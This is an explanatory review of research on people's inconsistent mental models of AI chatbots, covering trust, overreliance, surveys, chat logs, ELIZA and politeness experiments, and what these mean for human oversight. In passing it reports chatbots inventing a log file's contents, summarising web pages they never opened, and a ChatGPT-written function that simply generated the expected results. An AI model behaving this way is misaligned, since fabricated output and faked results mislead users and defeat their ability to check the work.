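# Inconsistent user mental models of AI and their effect on oversight

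## What is a mental model of an AI system, and when is it inconsistent?

A mental model of an AI system is a person's working idea of what the system is and how it behaves. The person uses this idea to predict the system's behavior and decide what to do with the system. Researchers who study how people use computers took the term from cognitive psychology and have increasingly applied it to AI since 2018, according to the research workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026).

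Marta, a hypothetical but ordinary user, comes home from hospital with a discharge letter she can't understand. She tells her sister that the chatbot on her phone is only a program that strings words together. Then she pastes the whole letter into it, including her name, date of birth and diagnosis, accepts its account of which symptoms she can ignore, and types "thank you, you've been so kind". It is hard to find a single belief about the chatbot that fits everything she said and did. Her beliefs matter because, if the chatbot is wrong about the symptoms, only she is in a position to notice.

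Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, watched people solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while thinking aloud, and questioned them afterwards. He concluded that most people's understanding of their devices is "surprisingly meager, imprecisely specified, and full of inconsistencies". Their models were incomplete, and people had only a limited ability to "run" them, meaning to work out in their heads what the machine would do next. The models were also unstable, because people forgot details they had not used for a while, and lacked firm boundaries, so users who had owned several calculators mixed up their features. Norman also called the models "unscientific", because people kept up habits they knew to be superstitious, and parsimonious, because people preferred pressing extra keys to doing extra thinking.

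Only the simplest of the three types of calculator in the study needed clearing before a new problem, but people cleared all three types, often pressing the button several times. Users of one type pressed ENTER more often than necessary and said they knew it. One explained that it was "just a superstition, but it makes me feel more comfortable". Everyone in the study was reasonably experienced, so practice had not removed the habit.

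People often base their mental model of a system on something more familiar. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a late-1980s report from the US National Academies, describes newcomers to word processing who thought of the program as a typewriter. They learned the letter keys easily but kept having trouble with backspace and return, which work differently on a typewriter. A person's framing of a system is the kind of thing they take it to be at a given moment, such as a typewriter in this case. A person might frame an AI system as a calculator, a colleague or a friend, and can switch between these framings within an evening.

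### Three kinds of inconsistency

A user can hold two contradictory beliefs at the same time. Marta might believe that the chatbot forgets everything she types once she closes the window, and also that it has got to know her over the past few months. *Six Misconceptions about Large Language Models* (Lin, 2026) describes both extremes, that a chatbot remembers everything about its user and that it remembers nothing, as common errors about large language models, the text-generating systems that chatbots run on. Training sets the numbers inside the model, and they do not change as Marta types. Her conversation is held in a temporary working memory of limited size, and the company may also keep a separate store of facts about her. How much a chatbot remembers therefore varies by product, but Marta's two beliefs cannot both be true of the same product.

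A person may be able to hold two inconsistent models because they never compare them. The National Academies report allows that one person can have several models. For example, someone who designs a system and later uses it can end up with two "somewhat compartmentalized understandings". Lin likewise holds that informal and technical accounts of language models can coexist in researchers and policymakers as well as lay users. If that is right, expertise doesn't guarantee a single coherent model.

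Beliefs can also shift between tasks or over time. Marta may treat the chatbot as a calculator when she does her accounts on Tuesday and as a confidant on Thursday night, without ever holding both views at once. Some shifts are improvements. Norman expected people to keep modifying their models as they used a device, and someone who used to think that a chatbot looked up its answers in a database becomes better informed when she learns that it doesn't. Shifts are worrying when a person's beliefs change but the system, the task and the evidence have stayed the same.

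The last kind of inconsistency is between what users say about the system and how they treat it. Marta, for example, calls it a "program" and then thanks it. This kind is the easiest to observe but the hardest to interpret, because an action conflicts with a belief only if the action itself expresses a belief.

People were polite to machines long before chatbots, and saying thank you has no downside. Similarly, Norman's users pressed the extra key because it took little physical effort and saved them from remembering how each machine worked. Pasting in a hospital letter is riskier, because the harm could be serious and Marta cannot take the letter back.

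Uncertainty can explain some behavior that looks inconsistent. The calculator users pressed CLEAR more often than necessary when starting afresh, because they feared clearing too little, and avoided it in the middle of a problem, because they feared clearing too much. They probably did not know exactly what the button cleared and acted cautiously each time, rather than holding two incompatible beliefs about it.

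### Wrong models and disagreeing people

A mental model can be consistent and still wrong. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) describes his own refrigerator, which had one dial marked "freezer" and another marked "fresh food". The labels suggest two independent controls, but each dial affected both temperatures. Norman suspected that a single cooling unit served both compartments. An owner who trusts the labels has a consistent model but will still get the temperature wrong, and because the refrigerator takes 24 hours to settle, she may never connect the mistake with its cause.

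People are prone to the same sort of error about language models. Lin's example is the slogan that they are "just autocomplete", which is partly true of their training (they learn to predict the next fragment of text) but is not a complete account of products that also search, run tools and act on the results. A person could hold that view steadily for years. The distinction between a false belief and an inconsistent one matters for any remedy, because a user with a coherent false belief lacks a fact, whereas Marta may already have the right fact and fail to use it when she pastes in the letter.

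People can disagree with one another about a system even when each person's mental model is consistent. The National Academies report describes an experiment in which Mayer and Bayman asked students experienced with calculators what a series of key presses would do. Some expected the machine to calculate after a number key, some after an operation key such as plus, and some only after the equals key. Each student may still have been consistent. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports work on chatbots by Rapp and colleagues, in which users with a computing background or long experience saw a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on, while novices saw it as the system acting on its own and found it uncanny. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) points to surveys in which people ascribe varying degrees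 of consciousness to AI, but a divided survey result is compatible with every respondent having a settled view.

To show inconsistency, a researcher needs at least two comparable readings from the same person, which are hard to get. Sanchez and colleagues list interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests, free drawing and card sorting among the methods now in use, each with its own assumptions about what a mental model is. Norman had earlier distinguished the user's model of a target system t, which he wrote M(t), from the researcher's model of that model, C(M(t)). If Marta calls the chatbot a program in an interview and draws it with a face an hour later, the conflict could be in M(t), or it could come from the different methods the researcher used to build C(M(t)).

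### Trust, reliance and calibration

Beliefs about a system affect what a person does with it partly through trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on what the system says or does. In their account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway to meet a deadline.

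Reliance goes wrong in two directions. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in a paper on how people use automation, gave the name "misuse" to relying on it too much and "disuse" to neglecting it. The usual terms now are overreliance, accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance, rejecting output that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, insist that overreliance is something a person does and not something a person feels. As probabilities:

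- overreliance = P(accept | AI wrong)
- underreliance = P(reject | AI right)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a system gives three users 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A decision counts as sound if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Sound decisions (of 100) |
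|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the answers | 76 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 92 |
| Accepts four in five at random | 64 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 68 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 80 |

The first two users each accept 80 answers, exactly the number that are right, so the overall acceptance rate doesn't show the difference between them. The third user makes more sound decisions than the second without checking any answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, warns that when a system is highly accurate, a person who simply complies will perform well but still have no ability to tell good advice from bad. If the system improved to 95 right answers in 100, the third user would make 95 sound decisions and accept all five errors.

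*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure of overreliance. It records the user's own answer before the advice appears, and counts overreliance only when the user was right and switched to the system's wrong answer. This leaves out people who would have made the same mistake alone. Marta asked the chatbot because she had no answer of her own, so the measure suits her case less well than it suits a laboratory task.

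Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See distinguish it from specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole. A user with high specificity might rely heavily on a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph but hardly at all for the dose of a drug. She would look inconsistent to anyone who recorded only her behaviour, but her behaviour would be appropriate if the chatbot really is better at editing than at giving doses.

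Automation bias is one of several causes of overreliance. It is the tendency to use an automated cue in place of one's own checking, and psychologists have studied it in many experiments. Overreliance can also occur when a person checks an answer carefully but misses the flaw and accepts it.

### Oversight and the behaviours it depends on

Oversight is a person's monitoring of an AI system and readiness to correct, override or stop it. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the ability to notice, question and intervene. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people whom an organisation appoints to supervise a "high-risk" system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 to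 stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI Approved*. Marta has not been appointed to this role, but she does the same job for her own conversation, with no training and no colleague to ask.

Rismani and colleagues add that system safety researchers name "inconsistent, inadequate, and incomplete" mental models as key obstacles to control. This is a reason to take inconsistency seriously, but the phrase also covers plain ignorance, and either could explain why a supervisor fails to act. Telling them apart requires looking at what people do, and four behaviours matter most.

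Reliance comes first because the harm a wrong answer can do depends on whether people act on it. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models as judges to sort 1,339 reports from a public database of AI incidents. They found that the number of cases involving overreliance rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and that these cases remained a sustained share of all reported incidents.

Users can rely on an AI system selectively only if they can detect its errors. One failure that Ibrahim and colleagues cite is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly included six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers had the training to look the cases up, but a user who never suspects an error won't correct it, even if she would be willing to.

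Disclosure, meaning what a person tells the system or lets it read, differs from the others because it can do harm even when every answer is correct. Users also control a system by deciding what it may see, and they do this before there is any output to check. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's .gitignore, a list of files for version-control software to skip. Acting on that belief, the programmer may unknowingly send confidential data to an outside company.

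Override is the last resort, and it can fail even when the controls work and people are on duty. Lee and See cite the case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

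## Do people say contradictory things about what AI is?

Some people do, occasionally within a single sentence. In 2025 a graduate student told an interviewer that they could not trust a chatbot because "it's just a mathematical framework that gives me words based on probabilities". By the end of the same sentence, the student had switched from calling the chatbot "it" to addressing it as "you". Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed this student and 35 others at one US research university for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*.

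### Two framings in one interview

Each hour-long interview took place over Zoom between May and September 2025. Of the 36 students, 15 had learned English as a foreign language and 24 worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. All but one used language models, mostly ChatGPT. The interviewer asked what they used the systems for, when the systems had failed them, how their trust had changed and what their friends did. The interviewer did not ask what an AI system is, so whatever the students said about that came up in passing.

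Viana and colleagues then checked the transcripts for two views of the system. They called a student's view "instrumental" if the student described the system as a tool, a machine or a service, and "anthropomorphic" if the student called it "he" or "she", described it as a friend, or chatted with it about things other than tasks. They found the instrumental view in 28 students, the anthropomorphic view in 25 and both in 20, a combination they call "perception switching".

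P20, the student who distrusted the "mathematical framework", also called the chatbot "he", thanked it and said please. P20 once asked for a recipe using only the food in the kitchen, and the chatbot suggested ingredients that weren't there three times in a row. After failures like this, P20 learned to word requests more precisely, and sometimes rudely, but felt bad about the rudeness. P20 knew that good manners made no difference to the answers but said, "Sometimes I feel like I'm talking to that person". Another student, P11, recalled pleading with a chatbot to stop making the same coding errors, then immediately said that it wasn't human and had no consciousness.

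Both students say what they know, that the system is a machine, and then what they feel or do, so neither quite asserts two incompatible things. P20's beliefs would conflict if P20 thought, for example, that the chatbot minds being insulted and also that nothing can bother it, but none of the published remarks goes that far. P20 has a belief and a feeling that doesn't match it, much as someone can know that a glass floor will hold and still be afraid to step on it. Viana and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the students "did not maintain stable mental models". They also argue that switching helps the students keep using a tool they distrust, but that is a separate question from whether the students hold contradictory beliefs.

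P22, a doctoral student whose first language is Burmese, had a practical reason to describe ChatGPT as a tool. P22 used it to put ideas into academic English and included screenshots of the process in the methods section of a qualifying paper. A few professors objected, and one who refused to accept the method lost their place on the examining board. P22 defended the method by comparing ChatGPT to statistics software or a calculator. Viana and colleagues comment that framing it as an independent collaborator would have violated academic norms. But "collaborator" is Viana and colleagues' word, and nothing they quote from P22 shows a switch between the two framings.

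P22's case therefore shows that a framing can have consequences, but it isn't evidence of inconsistency. It is also a reason to interpret the other students' statements carefully, because someone who calls an AI system a calculator may be stating a belief about how it works or arguing that they are allowed to use it. The same person might describe it differently to a friend.

The count of 20 switchers mostly reflects how common each framing was. Viana and colleagues counted a student as switching if both framings appeared anywhere in the hour, whether or not the student noticed. Since 28 of the 36 students used one framing and 25 used the other, at least 17 must have used both. About 19 would have used both if the two framings were unrelated (28 × 25 / 36 ≈ 19.4).

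Grammar may have slightly inflated the number of students counted as holding an anthropomorphic view. In many languages every noun is masculine or feminine, so someone who learned English later might call a chatbot "he", just as they might a table. The researchers found the anthropomorphic view in 12 of the 15 students with English as a foreign language and 13 of the 21 native speakers. The groups are too small to show whether pronouns explain the gap.

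The study also provides little evidence about how beliefs change over time, because it relies on what students remembered. One student, P33, described moving over two years from handing all their statistical coding to ChatGPT to using it as a last resort. P33 changed course after finding that ChatGPT had written a function that simply generated the expected results. P33 may have learned from experience, but the whole account comes from one interview, and people often misremember what they used to think. The interviewer's question, "How has your trust in language models changed over time?", was also leading, because a student whose trust had stayed the same would have had to reject its premise.

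Viana and colleagues also acknowledge that the students volunteered, so people with strong feelings about AI were probably overrepresented, and that some students may have exaggerated their competence or concern because using AI carries a stigma in academic work. The two researchers who developed the coding settled disagreements by discussion, and the study reports no statistic for how often they agreed independently. The study is good evidence that educated, regular users mix the two ways of talking, but much weaker evidence that they hold contradictory beliefs.

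### What surveys of the public can show

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked many more people a much simpler question in *From tools to thieves*. They recruited nearly 13,000 US adults online between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each month of the survey. They asked each person for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like ___ because ___". After discarding unusable answers, including some that seemed to be written by ChatGPT, they had 11,790. They used software to group similar metaphors, then merged the groups by hand into 20 categories. About a tenth of the answers fitted none of these categories.

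| Trend over the period | Metaphors, with their share of all answers |
|---|---|
| More common | assistant (8%), robot (8%), child (4%), teacher (3%), friend (2%), god (1%) |
| Less common | search engine (9%), computer (7%), mirror (4%), synthesizer (3%) |
| Other | tool (10%), brain (10%), library (5%), force shaping the future (5%), genie (4%), life form (2%), animal (2%), unexplored realm (2%), folklore character (1%), thief (0.5%) |

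To measure how human-like the metaphors were, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI" in each answer:

A = log( P(he or she) / P(it) )

An answer counted as anthropomorphic if A was above zero, meaning a human pronoun was more likely than "it". "AI is a teacher" qualifies, because "he is a teacher" is much more natural than "it is a teacher". By this measure, anthropomorphism rose by 34% over the period. The metaphors also became 41% warmer, or friendlier, while the competence they implied fell by 8%.

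The formula scores the wording of a metaphor, which can make AI sound more human than the person believes it is. One person compared AI to "a genius friend" but added that the friend lacked emotional capacity. Another chose a professor "because it always has the answer", a reason that would also fit an encyclopedia. Cheng and colleagues had told participants that they wanted to know how people thought about AI and that accuracy didn't matter, so a vivid comparison was a reasonable response.

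Each person gave only one metaphor, so the study can't show whether anyone was inconsistent. Sorting the answers into categories also hid some mixtures. One person wrote that AI was "like if google pretended to be a human", which combines two framings but was categorized as "search engine". Each month's sample consisted of different people, so the rise in "friend" could mean that individuals changed their minds or that later samples included more people who already thought that way. Cheng and colleagues recommend following the same individuals over time.

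Another difficulty is that people use the word "AI" for different things. In a survey of 5,119 US adults reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), chatbots were the most common answer to which technology first came to mind when people thought of AI, at 29%. Robots and science fiction followed at 8%, and images and videos at 7%. Another 3% named search engines. A person who calls AI frightening and later calls it harmless may seem inconsistent when she is describing two different things, such as the Terminator and a chatbot that suggests recipes.

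Surveys about consciousness measure more directly what people think AI is. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that one in five US adults in the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey thought some AI was already sentient, meaning it could have feelings such as pleasure or pain. The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, compared the 2023 answers with those from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and found significant changes in nine of 93 comparisons. People in 2023 saw existing AI systems as having greater mental abilities, such as analytical thinking, than people did in 2021.

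The institute ran AIMS again in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*). *AI and Consciousness* (2026) still cites a figure of about 20%, which may be out of date because chatbots have changed so much since 2023. The paper also notes that people generally attribute much less sentience to AI systems than to living things.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined this as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The public's mean was higher, at 16%, because a minority gave much larger numbers.

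The 5% and the one in five are compatible. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would presumably answer no if asked whether AI is sentient, and someone who puts it at 60% would answer yes. Probabilities also show how uncertain people are, which is lost in a yes-or-no answer. A user does not contradict herself if she calls a chatbot a program, thinks there is a 5% chance that it feels something, and thanks it just in case.

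The format of a survey question can also produce contradictions. Dreksler and colleagues asked some people how likely AI was to have subjective experience by certain dates, and the public's median for 2100 was 60%. They asked others to name the year by which the chance would reach a certain level, and the public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075. The two versions gave similar results for the middle of the forecast but not for the top end. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI would never have subjective experience was 25%, which is inconsistent with a 90% chance by 2075. But people who had to name a year could not answer "never", which the researchers say may have made the dates too early.

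Repeating a survey shows whether individuals have changed their minds only if the same people answer each time. AIMS excluded anyone who had taken part before. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 adults say AI is sentient one year, and 200 of the same 1,000 say so two years later. From these totals alone, anywhere from none to 400 of them could have changed their minds. With a new sample each time, a researcher can't tell whether people hold settled but differing views or many of them keep changing sides.

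### Repeated requests in programmers' chat logs

Chat logs can show the same person using a system more than once, with no interviewer present. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied a public collection of over a million conversations with a free chatbot from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models but could not open web pages, run code, produce images or remember earlier conversations. To find users who asked for these things anyway, the researchers used language models to pick out likely cases from 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python. After removing duplicates and conversations in other languages, they were left with 754 hand-checked conversations, 450 of which contained at least one apparent misconception.

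In 221 conversations, the user seemed to expect the chatbot to read a web page or other online content. Users also treated it as a calculator (85 conversations), asked it to run code (84) or asked for a picture or other output that wasn't text (62). Another 26 cases fell into four rarer types, such as expecting the chatbot to remember an earlier conversation or obey the command "clear". Many current chatbots can do most of these things, so users making the same requests today would often be right to expect them to work.

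Some of these users seem to have been consistently wrong. O'Brien and colleagues roughly identified users by their IP addresses, although several people can share an address and one person can have several. Of the 144 users who seemed to expect the AI to have internet access, 26 did so in more than one conversation. None of the 62 who asked for pictures did so again in another conversation.

The feedback users got may explain the difference. The chatbot explicitly refused in 63% of the conversations about pictures but in only 25% of those about internet access, and it sometimes described the contents of a page it had never opened. A missing picture is easier to notice than a made-up summary. O'Brien and colleagues also consider the possibility that users who got a clear refusal stopped using the chatbot and so no longer appeared in the logs.

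A few conversations look more like real conflicts. One user began, "i have code that you and i were working on earlier", and pasted in the script as if the chatbot no longer had it, but then objected when the chatbot treated the code as new. Another spent five turns asking for graphs of share prices, although the chatbot had explained that it couldn't create images.

In other cases the chatbot was inconsistent. When a user kept asking for the contents of a log file, it first said it had no access to any such file and later invented the contents. A user who then concluded that it could read files would have changed her mind in response to evidence, even though the evidence was false.

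Logs record requests, so researchers can only infer the beliefs behind them. Someone who types "sing" may expect a song or may just be curious about what will happen. O'Brien and colleagues therefore call their findings "potential" misconceptions. They also treat their counts as minimums, since the language models they used for screening probably missed some cases.

Even researchers who read the same conversation often disagreed about what the user believed. In a trial run, O'Brien and colleagues compared four sets of labels and found a kappa of 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, when users asked whether a program "works", the researchers couldn't agree on whether the users expected the chatbot to run it or only to read it. They dropped that category, kept the eight clearest ones and tried again with three annotators. Kappa was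 0.62 at first, and 0.72 after they discussed their differences and tightened the definitions.

Whether a graduate student in the interviews regards a chatbot as a tool or a person is a vaguer question than whether someone expects it to open a link. Two readers could easily have disagreed about many of the students, and without an agreement statistic we can't know how often they would have.

### How the method shapes the answer

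Researchers have many ways of finding out what someone thinks an AI system is. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a 2026 review of 88 studies, found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the customs of the research community than on theory. Sanchez and colleagues warn that the variety of methods makes results difficult to compare. The choice of method also affects how much inconsistency a study will find.

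Many of the everyday words people use in interviews, such as "know", have more than one meaning. P22, who compared ChatGPT to a calculator, also said that it "doesn't know Burmese well enough". P33 said that it had generated "what it knew I wanted to like see". P22 probably meant only that ChatGPT handles Burmese badly, though a literal reader could take both remarks as claims about a mind. Similarly, a user might say that her chatbot knows her date of birth and, ten minutes later, that it doesn't really know anything. These statements are consistent if she means that it has the date on record but understands nothing. An interviewer could find out by asking what she means by "know".

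Interviews can also hide a contradiction. If the interviewer asks Marta to explain what the chatbot is, she will probably try to give one coherent account and leave out the evening when she confided in it. Thinking aloud reduces this problem, because people talk while they use the system and have less time to tidy up their views. But people also learn as they use it. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) cites an experiment in which people playing a word-guessing game with an AI partner tended to revise their ideas about the AI when something unexpected happened. A researcher who pooled everything a player said, ignoring the order, would mistake learning for contradiction. The same paper recommends studying players' moves as well as what they say, since people can't report everything that guides their behaviour.

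Rating scales keep the wording fixed, which makes answers easier to compare, but a single number can mean several things. If Marta rates her chatbot's understanding at 50 out of 100, she may be unsure, or she may think it half understands her. She may also be averaging two views of it, as a calculator when she does her accounts and as a confidant when she talks to it at night. Scales can also create contradictions, because some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. They might agree that AI has feelings and, a page later, that it has none.

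Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people to predict what the system will do. A researcher could ask Marta whether the chatbot will be able to repeat her date of birth in a new conversation tomorrow. If she says no on Monday and yes on Wednesday, and neither the product nor her experience of it has changed, ambiguity in the word "know" can't explain the difference. She might have been guessing both times, so the researcher should also ask how sure she is. This method is less useful for finding out whether she thinks of the chatbot as a person or a thing, because people who disagree about that could make the same predictions.

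## Do people treat AI as a person while denying that it is one?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the mid-1960s to hold typed conversations, most famously as a psychotherapist. His secretary watched him work on it for a long time before she asked to try it. Weizenbaum (1967) wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that "of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", but after typing a few sentences, she turned to him and asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

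ELIZA worked by looking for a keyword in the user's sentence, matching the sentence against patterns stored with that word, and rearranging the pieces into a reply. When one user typed that her boyfriend had made her come here, it replied "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". If no pattern matched, it produced an empty remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum chose the role of a therapist because when a therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question, rather than that the therapist is ignorant about boats.

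Weizenbaum thought the secretary's request showed how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. In a 1976 book he went further and wrote that very short exposure to ELIZA could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". But the secretary made her request to Weizenbaum, who was watching her type. Someone writing in a diary would also want privacy from her boss, so the request doesn't show that the secretary took ELIZA for a person.

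Before people's first conversation with ELIZA, Weizenbaum also told them to think of a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to pretend throughout that they were talking to one. If he told his secretary the same, she was following instructions and may well have been typing something private. She had watched him build ELIZA, so he inferred that she knew it was a machine, but he doesn't report asking her what she thought of it.

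Berry and Ciston (2024), who study ELIZA's history, considered whether the secretary was fictional or a composite of several users, though they later said they were fairly sure they knew her name. The story illustrates the question well, but it is poor evidence of whether people treat AI as a person while denying that it is one.

### The politeness experiments

Experiments can do better because they can compare what people say with what they do. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) describe taking published findings about how people treat one another, replacing "person" with "computer" and running the studies again. Researchers call the resulting theory "computers are social actors", or CASA.

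One finding they borrowed was that people speak more kindly about someone when he asks them himself than when a third party asks. If a mayor asks you how he is doing, you will probably say he is doing well and save your complaints for a pollster. The mayor also hears less varied answers than the pollster, because most people give him the same polite answer.

Reeves and Nass recruited 22 people for their first version of the experiment with computers. Each sat alone at a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and participants reported how much they already knew about each one. The computer then gave them a test, marked it, and displayed a message saying that the computer had done a great job as a tutor. Participants thought their answers determined which facts they saw next, but everyone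 got the same facts in the same order.

Half of the participants then used the same computer to answer questions about its performance. The other half answered the same questions on a second computer across the room. Both groups rated how well 22 adjectives, including "accurate", "friendly" and "helpful", described their tutoring session with the first computer. Those who answered on the first computer gave higher ratings on 20 of the 22, and their ratings varied less. In follow-up experiments, people who rated the computer on paper also gave lower ratings than people who rated it on its own screen. Giving the computer a voice did not strengthen the effect.

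When the researchers revealed their prediction, every participant denied having been polite to a computer and said they never would be. But the two groups differed only in which computer they used to answer, so unless the result was a fluke, that difference affected at least some participants' ratings, and their denials were wrong. The experiment can't identify those participants because each person rated the tutor only once.

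All the participants used a computer daily and many wrote programs, so they were not confused about computers. None said they had been pretending that the computer was a person. Participants who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both. Politeness to the programmer, which some people suggested as an explanation when they heard about the results, should therefore have raised the ratings on both.

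Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argue that people "mindlessly apply social rules" to computers. They mean that a few cues, such as language and turn-taking, trigger a well-practised routine before the person considers whether it suits the situation. They reject anthropomorphism as an explanation, since they take it to involve a real belief that the computer has human qualities. Reeves and Nass add an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people respond to social behaviour automatically and have to make an effort to treat its source as a tool.

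I would be wary of one step in this argument.

Reeves and Nass hold that people cannot report their own social responses to computers, so they discount participants' denials that they were being polite. Yet they accept the same participants' word that they weren't pretending. If participants could be polite without knowing it, they might also have had a half-formed sense that the computer would mind a bad review. The experiment shows that participants' behavior didn't match what they said, but it doesn't show why.

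### A replication thirty years later

If the response is as old as the human brain, it should not have changed since the 1990s. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment in the Netherlands with 132 people, whose average age was about 23, and followed the original scripts closely. The computer praised its own teaching and called itself "this computer", never "I". Afterwards, 74 people rated the computer on that same machine, and 58 did so on an identical machine in the next room.

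| Average rating (out of 10) | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, published in 1994 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar's replication | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Ratings also varied by about the same amount in Heyselaar's two groups. She reports that the original comparison had only 10 people in each group and found a very large effect, about 1.6 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual ratings differ). Her own data are consistent with an effect of at most about a third of a standard deviation. She could therefore have missed a small amount of politeness to desktop computers, but not an effect as large as the original.

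Heyselaar argues that people's tendency to treat computers as social actors depends on novelty. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily mostly wrote documents and emails, and a computer that taught them and commented on its own work was new. She points out that researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. She expects people to stop treating today's chatbots this way too, once they get used to them.

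However, her experiment did not vary novelty. The two studies also differed in country, decade and equipment, and a chatbot would probably still have been novel in 2003. *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* also counts against her account, because it suggests that novelty alone isn't enough. It reports a test of 25 people on handheld computers and a smartphone. None had used a handheld computer before, yet they made fewer positive comments and more negative ones when the device was present.

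Another possibility is that the original effect was smaller than it appeared. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it, although Reeves and Nass got their result more than once. Heyselaar suggests that because people now expect computers to share data, her participants may have assumed the first machine would see what they typed on the second, and been polite on both. Consistent with this, both of her groups gave ratings close to those of the "polite" group in 1994, but Dutch students in the 2020s may simply be more generous raters than Stanford students were.

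### Systems that hold a conversation

The effect might return with chatbots, which answer whatever people type, often sympathetically. A desktop computer that displays facts and praises itself gives people little to respond to. To find out whether people treat a chatbot as more human than they say it is, a researcher needs both an explicit and an implicit measure from each participant. The explicit measure is the participant's answer to a direct question, and the implicit one is inferred from behavior, such as their choice of words.

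Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, took both measures from 1,101 people. Each person chatted for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers instructed one version to behave in human-like ways, such as expressing empathy or describing feelings, and the other to avoid doing so. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about how human-like the chatbot seemed and wrote a short description of it. The researchers scored each description with the pronoun measure that Cheng and colleagues used on metaphors, which estimates whether "he or she" would fit better than "it".

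Both scores were higher for the more human-like chatbot. The average questionnaire score was 4 out of 5 for that chatbot and 3.25 for the other version. In the typical description, a human pronoun was four times as likely as "it" for the human-like chatbot and three times as likely for the other. The published test statistics suggest that the questionnaire result was much stronger. A randomly chosen user of the human-like chatbot would score higher than a randomly chosen user of the other version about 71% of the time on the questionnaire, but only about 52% of the time on the description (assuming the test included everyone). A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

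If people's denials concealed a strong automatic response, one might expect the opposite result, with the chatbot's behaviour changing their word choice more than their stated opinions. The descriptions may just be a noisier measure than the questionnaire. The questionnaire also doesn't ask whether the chatbot is a person, and someone can rate a waxwork four out of five for human-likeness while knowing that it isn't a person.

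The bigger limitation is that Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues compared the two groups on each measure separately. They don't report how many people rated the chatbot as machine-like and then described it as they would a person. This section is about those people, and the researchers have the data to count them.

Other researchers have tried to measure the automatic response with a questionnaire. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish "mindful" anthropomorphism, in which a person deliberately ascribes human qualities to a machine, from "mindless" anthropomorphism, in which the person does so without realising it. They asked 76 students whether a charity's chatbot seemed human-like, natural and lifelike to measure mindful anthropomorphism, and whether it had qualities such as being likeable, sociable and friendly to measure the mindless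 kind.

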